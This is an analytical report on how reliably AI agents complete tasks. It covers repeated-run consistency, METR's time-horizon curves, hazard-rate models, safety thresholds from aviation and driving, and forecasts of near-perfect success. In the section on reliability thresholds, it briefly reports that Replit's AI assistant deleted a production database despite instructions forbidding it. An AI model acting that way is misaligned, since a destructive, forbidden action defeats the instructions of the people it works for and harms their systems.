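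*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Anthropic's Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could have counted as solved up to 12 tasks that it passed unreliably. It failed the other 63 in all five runs, and those consistent failures are the main reason it looks steady by the usual breakdown, with just 22% of the variance in its scores within tasks.

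*ORAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on planning and optimization problems like those companies face in scheduling and logistics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 14 in all three, fewer than a third of the 47. Its pass rate at each difficulty level varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 percentage points, so the pass rates alone do not show how inconsistent the agent was on individual tasks.

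Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ranks a broader set of 18 models by pass^5 on routine business tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, several other GPT and Claude models followed in the high 40s, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 33%.

Pass^5 rises with both accuracy and consistency, so this ranking can't separate the two. An agent could score 52% by always solving the same 52% of tasks, or by solving every task with a probability of 88%. The ranking also predates the GPT-6 models, and Bi and colleagues' results suggest that some of those models repeat their successes far more often, at least on one kind of task.

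### Variance on long tasks

*Beyond pass@1* reports that the results of frontier models vary more on long tasks. Weaker models may look steadier on these tasks simply because they fail them every time, so the finding may not mean that greater ability brings greater variance where agents matter most.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds independently with a probability of 90% for a weaker model and 99% for a stronger one.

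| Steps | Weaker model: success | Weaker model: variance | Stronger model: success | Stronger model: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.242 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.107 | 82% | 0.149 |
| 70 | 0.06% | 0.0006 | 49% | 0.250 |

As tasks grow from 5 to 70 steps, the stronger model's variance rises fivefold, while the weaker model's falls almost to zero. Users would still prefer the stronger model for the longest tasks, since it is a tenth as likely to make a mistake at any step. At 70 steps it succeeds about half the time, and the weaker model has about the same success rate and the same variance at 7 steps. Greater ability has therefore raised the task length at which results are least predictable from about 7 steps to about 70.

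A fair comparison would therefore match models by success rate instead of by task length, or divide each model's variance by its maximum at that length. If the stronger model still varied more, its inconsistency on long tasks would need another explanation, such as having more routes it might take.

Sorting results by difficulty partly tests the effect of task length, since harder tasks are often longer. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on hard questions and others were less consistent. Most models' use of time and money became less predictable on hard questions, and the Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on them.

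In *ORAgentBench*, the share of tasks with mixed results was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, but the share of successes that the agent could repeat was not:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 | 34% |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 | 29% |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 | 29% |

The average success rate was lower on the hard tasks, and so was the maximum possible variance. These counts imply that the within-task variance was about half of its maximum on easy tasks and at least 56% of its maximum on hard ones. Chance may therefore have affected the results on hard tasks somewhat more than the lower success rate alone would explain, though with three runs of one agent, the difference could itself be due to chance. The counts of repeated successes matter more to someone deciding whether to hand over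 such work. Of the tasks the agent solved at least once, it solved 7 of the 18 easy ones in every run, but only 1 of the 11 hard ones.

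## Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

Because agents succeed less often on longer tasks, researchers can describe an agent by the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes these lengths, called time horizons, for success rates of 50% and 80%. If the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon, reliability would seem to be lagging behind ability. METR calls the two trends very similar, but in curves fitted to models' results, the gap between the two horizons is wider for the strongest models of early 2026 than for those of 2025. Much of the widening may come from how researchers fit the curves, and there is no sign that agents varying more between runs caused it.

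### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person between about a second and more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

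An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate S from the human time t:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, are (t/h)^β. With β = 1, a task twice as long has twice the odds of failure. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

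The success rate in a time horizon is an average over tasks as well as runs, so an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour may have a higher or lower chance than 80% on a particular one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

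If the success probabilities in the mixed third are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the within-task variance is roughly a third of 1/6, or 0.056. That is 22% of the maximum possible variance at a mean of 50%, close to the 27% for the most accurate agents on GAIA. Most of the uncertainty at GPT-5's 50% horizon therefore comes from which task it gets, and the rest comes from variation between attempts at the same task.

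### The latest horizons and doubling times

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model, at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, judging from figures in a research note Alexander Barry wrote for METR that month. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

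When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so the data barely constrain the curve for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, only five of which have human timings. A small share of the tasks can change the result substantially. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

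METR's next update, in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

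How fast the 50% horizon doubles depends on the period:

| Models released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 89 days |

METR calculated these figures in January 2026. In March it corrected a fitting error that had made the curves slightly too flat, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The true doubling times are therefore probably a little longer.

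METR gives no separate doubling time for the 80% horizon in these publications. It says the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar and expects the same at stricter success levels.

The doubling times are less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not affect the growth rate because it would shift all models equally.

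### What the curve implies for stricter success rates

To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) = p and solve for t:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is 4^(−1/β) of the 50% horizon. At 99% it is 1/99, which gives 99^(−1/β).

| Slope β | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 46 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 312 |
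| 0.6 | 10.1 | 2,119 |

If β stays the same from one generation to the next, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all grow by the same factor. If that growth is also steady, models reach 80% and 99% success on tasks of a given length a constant time after they reach 50%. If β falls, these delays get longer, especially the one for 99%.

A small error in β therefore has little effect on the 80% horizon but a large effect on the 99% horizon. For related reasons, METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An agent that fails 2% of the most trivial tasks has no 99% horizon, but METR's curve would still give it one because the curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter.

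### Has the gap between 50% and 80% widened?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve to METR's data for each model separately. The published slopes let us calculate the other horizons for the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. Zhao used only tasks with at least two runs, so some of the 50% horizons differ considerably from METR's. The models are listed roughly in order of release.

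| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio | 99% horizon (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 188 | 41 | 4.6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 20 | 4.9 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 23 | 4.3 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 42 | 5.7 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 55 | 4.0 | 136 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 | 68 | 5.0 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 52 | 5.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 129 | 8.0 | 63 |
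| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 63 | 7.4 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 68 | 9.8 | 20 |

The 50% horizon was 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizon for the first seven models and 7 to 10 times as long for the last three. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 6.6-fold and the 80% horizon grew 3.3-fold, so on these fits reliability improved, but more slowly than the 50% horizon.

At 99% success, the fitted curves imply no progress, and Opus 4.6's horizon is shorter than Opus 4's. It's hard to believe that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is nearly seven times as long, got no better at tasks that take a person half a minute. More likely, the fitted slopes are misleading for short tasks.

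Barry showed that a few failures on very short tasks can flatten METR's fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so if a model scores 90% where the curve predicted 99.9%, the fit becomes flatter. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results to perfect success on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

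The ratio also varies for a single model. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5 had a ratio of 3.5 on METR's older task suite and 5.7 on the newer one. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's own figures for GPT-5 on the older suite were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Changing the tasks or the fitting method can therefore change the ratio about as much as a new model generation appears to.

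The best evidence against a real change in slope is how well curves with one slope for all models predict results on tasks they weren't fitted to. Barry hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and found that the shared-slope curves predicted the hidden tasks best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did best on 11.

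If all models share one slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon must be the same for every model. Barry's figures give a ratio of about 5.2, which corresponds to a β of 0.84. Opus 4.6 would then have horizons of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%. Its 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes, six times as long as in the table.

The better predictions from a shared slope show that the data are too noisy to estimate each model's slope separately. The slopes may still differ, but the last three rows are not enough to establish a trend. The models in those rows were also the closest to the end of the task suite.

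### Errors in human times and differences between tasks

Errors in the measured or estimated human times flatten the curve of success rate against task length, even if the agent is perfectly consistent. Barry estimated that 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true human time, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3.

Errors in recorded task times can make a perfectly consistent agent look unreliable. Suppose an agent always solves tasks that truly take a person less than 4 hours and always fails longer ones, so its horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% are all 4 hours. If true times scattered around the recorded ones as widely as Barry found for the experts' estimates, some tasks recorded as one hour would really take five, and the agent would fail them. Its 50% horizon would still appear to be 4 hours, but its 80% horizon would appear to be about 1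 hour 40 minutes and its 99% horizon about 21 minutes.

To estimate the effect on real models, Barry added further random errors to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to 6, near the value for the 2025 models in Zhao's fits. Barry stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain. For the 80% horizon, anything from no change to a 50% increase was plausible.

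A similar problem would remain even if the human times were exact, because two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Jonas Moss fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. The model can estimate the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or the average success rate over all tasks of that length. The average curve is flatter because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Zhao reports that the choice between the two changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. It matters much less at 50%.

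Both versions are valid, but they answer different questions. A company that will give an agent many unfamiliar one-hour tasks needs the average. If the company cares about one particular kind of task, neither figure helps much, and it would do better to test the agent on that task repeatedly.

Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion when they estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain can also move a model's 80% horizon across the 2-to-30-minute range while its 50% horizon, already beyond that range, grows much less. The ratio between the two horizons can therefore rise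 and fall again without any change in how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get harder.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The data provide little evidence about 99% success, so forecasts at that level depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Several researchers have tried to derive the shape from how agents fail, using survival analysis, the statistics of how long people live or machines last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute.

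In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant over the length of a task. The agent would then have a half-life. If it completed half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of it.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

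S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the hazard rate falls (κ below 1), stays constant (κ = 1) or rises (κ above 1). Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and around 0.37 for humans. The human estimate would mean that people who get through the start of a task seldom fail later.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and abandoned the constant hazard rate. He noted that κ clustered around 0.6 and had changed little as models improved, while the overall hazard rate had dropped. If that is right, the 50% and 99% horizons have grown at about the same pace. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, and he was puzzled that its κ was similar to that of the other models.

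The choice of curve makes little difference in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with a constant hazard rate on a set of mathematical programming problems, and both ranked the models alike and gave horizons of similar size. At 99% the choice matters a great deal, as these curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours show:

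| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last two curves nearly agree at 80% and differ almost fourfold at 99%. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord estimates a twentyfold difference at 99%. Those curves fit about equally well, so the data are not enough to choose between them.

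Zhao proved in November 2026 that success curves cannot settle the argument about hazard rates either, because they compare different tasks, and differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Average success is 74% at 10 minutes, 47% at one hour and 44% at two hours. It drops quickly and then levels off because by one hour the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones.

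METR's curve with β = 1 arises in just this way. If each task has a constant hazard rate λ, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, average success at length t is

∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. Zhao shows more generally that METR's curve with any slope β of 1 or less is compatible with a falling, a constant or a rising hazard rate within each task, except that β = 1 excludes a falling power-law rate. The same holds for Hamilton's curves, so a κ of 0.6 does not show that agents become safer as they go along. Ord had pointed out in a footnote in 2025 that averaging over tasks could produce such an appearance.

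Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from what happens during a task. In Zhao's model, the repeated runs of METR's strongest agents suggest a rising hazard rate, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out a constant rate for any of the ten strongest models on the newer suite. Interpreting the results as a rising hazard rate also assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a complete ten-minute task.

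Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous number by one listed value and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got all 24 steps of the shorter task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 runs when they were the first half of a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96 steps. The largest single cause of the drop in both models was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

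Longer tasks can thus make even their first steps harder, and data on whether an agent finished cannot distinguish this effect from risk that accumulates during the task. The models were small and the task was artificial, so the effect on real agents may differ. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

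### What repeated runs add

METR's individual runs show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, which curves of success against task length cannot. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by agent and task and counted the groups in which every run had the same outcome. If success depended only on the agent, the task's length and independent chance, about 60% of the groups would be unanimous, but 83% were. Even the 60% is high because most tasks are either far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

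Agents are therefore much more consistent on a given task than you would expect from their success rate at that length. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and an agent tends to solve or fail the same ones each time. Runs could also agree because they shared a fault, such as a server problem during one batch. Zhao tested this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Same-batch pairs did not clearly agree more often, though the test would often miss a modest difference.

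A stricter horizon measures this consistency directly, as the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs (a pass^4 of 50%). Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated it from METR's data, and Zhao reports the results. Averaged over models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older suite and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one.

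The observed factor of 2.3 is about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between two extreme cases. If agents got the same result on every run of a task, the two horizons would be equal, giving a factor of 1. If all tasks of the same length had the same success probability, agents would have a 50% chance of four successes in a row only at the length where each run succeeds 84% of the time. On METR's curve with β = 1, that length is 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

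Zhao's model gives an estimate, for each agent, of the factor by which the four-run horizon is shorter than the single-run horizon. Whether this factor changes with ability helps show whether consistency lags behind mean performance. The model sets the probability of success on a task to exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length, s is a time scale, Z is the task's difficulty and k describes how failures grow with length. The probability that four runs all succeed is the fourth power of this, exp(−4Z(t/s)^k), which equals the probability of one success on an equally difficult task that is 4^(1/k) times as long. The four-run horizon is therefore shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k).

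Zhao's estimates of k imply a median factor of 2.5 for all 20 models on the newer suite and 2.0 for the ten with the longest horizons. Among those ten, the factor was 2.8 for Claude Opus 4 and between 1.6 and 2.2 for the rest, including the three newest. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that more capable agents repeat their successes slightly more consistently. Zhao declines to interpret the trend because the estimates may depend on how long the tasks are relative to each agent's horizon.

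The estimate for any one model is also very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the factor's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 3.6, and the factors are higher when the analysis includes only human-timed tasks or only tasks with estimated times. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that consistency improves with ability.

However, it makes growing randomness between runs a less likely explanation for the widening gap at 80%. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon doubled, from 4.9 to 9.8. If randomness had caused this, the four-run factor should also have risen, but the estimate fell from 2.8 to 2.1. Any real widening more likely reflects tasks that the newer model consistently fails, even though humans finish them quickly. A user can find such tasks by testing, as with agent A in the first section, but a forecast based only on the 80% horizon would count them as unreliability.

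## Forecasting when high-stakes reliability thresholds will be met

A regulator deciding whether an AI system may act alone needs to know when its failure rate will drop to one in a thousand, or one in a billion. Published trends mostly describe tasks that models complete 50% or 80% of the time. To predict near-perfect reliability from such a trend, a forecaster has to assume that failures will keep falling at a known pace once they are rare. Estimates of that pace from two of the best datasets differ by a factor of almost five.

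### Thresholds in aviation, industry and driving

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for airliner makers, sorts system failures by the harm they do and sets lower probability limits for the more harmful ones.

| Severity | Typical effect | Accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
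| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, allowing 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

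For approval, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, in addition to the numerical threshold. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy this requirement if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail in fewer than one in 10 cases at level 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. (The 10⁻⁵ that Rabanser and colleagues give for level 4 is the lower end of that level's range.) For functions that run continuously, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

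The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include road and track tests with pass-or-fail criteria. The criteria must hold for every safety-relevant combination of conditions the vehicle may meet in its approved use, such as speed, road curvature and brightness. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle would handle untested conditions safely. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle doesn't behave unpredictably, and authorities may not grant approval based on computer simulations alone.

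These requirements are all absolute, but debates about driverless cars often compare the cars with human drivers instead. A system can meet one kind of threshold and miss the other. If people fail at a task 4% of the time, a system that fails 2% of the time fails half as often as they do, but 20 times as often as a 0.1% limit allows.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo's own analysis found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By that comparison, Waymo had passed the threshold of human-level safety.

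In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. A widely shared video of another incident the next day shows a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering work zones where people were present.

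The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they don't add to the count of injury crashes. More incidents like these wouldn't change the 82% figure. The regulator was responding to a specific, recurring error, which an average over all driving can easily hide.

Three Waymo cars made the same error at the same place, which also suggests a shared fault more than bad luck. The published facts don't include how many other Waymo cars handled the closure correctly, so we can't tell whether the error happens every time or only sometimes.

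### The forecasting argument

Forecasts of when AI will be reliable enough for some high-stakes use tend to rest on four premises:

1. Mean scores follow a steady trend.
2. The threshold is a failure rate on a fixed set of tasks.
3. Failures on those tasks fall at a known rate.
4. Test conditions match the conditions of use.

If all four premises hold, the forecaster can predict the date by extending the trend until it crosses the threshold. Waymo's case casts doubt on the second and fourth, because the regulator's objection concerned a kind of situation that makes up a small part of driving.

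### Do mean scores follow a trend?

The first premise is the best supported. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, and *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found similar growth with a different method. It estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then converted difficulty into human working time. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. The result is only partly independent of METR's, because the conversion used METR's data on how long tasks take humans.

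The trend is more certain than its pace. When METR moved to a revised set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same.

We can infer little about high reliability from either trend. Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if a model succeeded in at least half of its attempts, so their results would not change if a model went from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding every time.

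### Is the threshold a failure rate on a fixed set of tasks?

Safety standards limit particular kinds of harm, while a benchmark counts failures of every kind. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A typical benchmark would count that as one failed task, the same as an answer in the wrong format.

A forecaster needs to know what share of failures is dangerous. Suppose a use allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 tasks. An overall failure rate of 1% meets that limit if one failure in 100 is dangerous, but the rate has to fall to 0.01% if every failure is. The share may change as models improve, because the failures that remain may differ from the ones that have disappeared.

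A reliability threshold also depends on whether it is set per task or over a period of use. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of running without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models by counting future tasks instead of hours. A system that fails on 0.1% of tasks and handles 1,000 independent tasks a day has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a failure.

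The tasks also change in practice, because people give harder work to better models. A threshold set for one job, such as approving standard refunds, avoids this problem only if the job stays the same.

### How fast do failures fall?

The three examples that follow are illustrations, not forecasts. Each makes a simple assumption about how errors fall and shows what it would imply.

If the failure rate halves every six months, reducing it from 10% to 0.1% would take about 3.3 years, because a hundredfold reduction requires log₂(100), or about 6.6, halvings. Each further tenfold reduction would take another 1.7 years.

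This forecast would be wrong if the model always failed on a small share of tasks. If that share is 0.1% and the other failures halve every six months, the total failure rate never falls to 0.1%. After two years, however, the rate would be 0.72%, close to the forecast 0.63%. Detecting the difference would take roughly 30,000 independent trials, so the forecaster could easily miss it until progress stalled.

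The second illustration uses METR's curve, in which the slope β sets how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the pace METR found for models since 2023, they grow 99-fold in about 28.5 months, so models would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length that long after reaching 50%. The table gives the delay in months for other slopes and success rates.

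| Slope β | Delay to 80% | Delay to 99% | Delay to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.6 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 35.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.6 | 14.3 | 47.5 | 71.4 |

The choice of slope changes the delay by less than six months at 80% reliability but by more than two years at 99.9%. Using METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 would shorten every delay by about a third, while using the six-month doubling time that Liu and colleagues found would lengthen every delay by about 40%.

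In the third illustration, C is training computation as a multiple of today's. Suppose the systematic part of the error (squared bias) is 0.1 × C^(−0.3) and the variance part is 0.1 × C^(−0.1).

| Computation (C) | Systematic error | Variance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 10² | 2.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| 10⁵ | 0.32% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

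Reaching a total of 0.1% takes about 10²⁰ times the computation, because variance accounts for nearly all the error that remains. If both parts fell at the faster rate, 10^7.7 times would be enough. (For pass-or-fail results, squared bias can't be smaller than the square of the failure rate, so it would have to fall more slowly after about 10¹⁰. It would still be too small to affect the answer.)

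A forecaster would not see the problem in early data. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales to the first hundredfold increase in computation would lead them to predict that 10¹³ times the computation was enough, which is too low by a factor of ten million. However, the exponents in this example are invented. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell more slowly than bias on the hardest questions, but the trend was noisy and didn't hold on easier questions, so we don't know whether real models have a gap this large.

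### A published forecast of near-perfect success

Few researchers have published forecasts of when AI models will reach success rates near 100%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The MIT FutureTech team used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and about 12,000 written tasks based on a US government catalogue of occupations. Five of the models answered each task. Workers experienced in the relevant job rated the responses from 1 to 9, and a response counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning it was usable without edits.

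On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, the researchers expect 88–97% success on most of the tasks by 2030, and say models could reach near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by 2035. They consider these dates optimistic because growth in computing power may slow.

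The dates depend on a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate) rise by 0.411 a year. If p is the success rate, the failure rate falls at a proportional rate of 0.411 × p a year, which increases as p approaches 1. This explains why the curve implies that failures halve every 1.7 years near 100% success, faster than the 2.2 to 2.8 years the researchers report for the range they observed.

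For a 90-minute task at the lowest acceptable quality, the published coefficients give 94% success at the start of 2030, 99% in 2034 and 99.9% in 2040. "Near-perfect" in 2035 would therefore still mean nearly one failure in 100 tasks. On this curve, the failure rate takes about 11.5 years to fall from 10% to 0.1%.

METR's data imply a very different timeline. With β = 1, each doubling of the time horizon halves the odds of failure on a task of any given length. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the same improvement takes about 29 months. The two studies differ much less on the growth of time horizons, which double every 2.7 months in the MIT data. Success in the MIT data hardly depends on task length, so a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues recognize this and prefer the success rate as their measure of progress.

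Errors in the recorded task times can flatten such a curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the gap with METR. They think the difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. METR mostly uses software tasks that a program can mark, while the MIT tasks are open-ended and depend on a person's judgment. The pace measured on one kind of work may therefore be useless for forecasting another.

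The forecast also shares some weaknesses with most extrapolations to very high success rates:

- One worker judged each response. If 2% of good responses got a low rating because the worker was careless or unusually strict, even a perfect model would score only 98%.
- The researchers checked their 2030 forecast with a second type of curve and got similar results. But on both curves, failures end up falling by a constant percentage each year, so the check can't reveal a group of persistent failures.
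- No model answered the same task twice, so the data don't show whether a failure would happen again on a second attempt.
- The newest models in the study date from August 2025. It includes none of the GPT-6 models, one of which solved far more tasks on every attempt than another in Bi and colleagues' tests.

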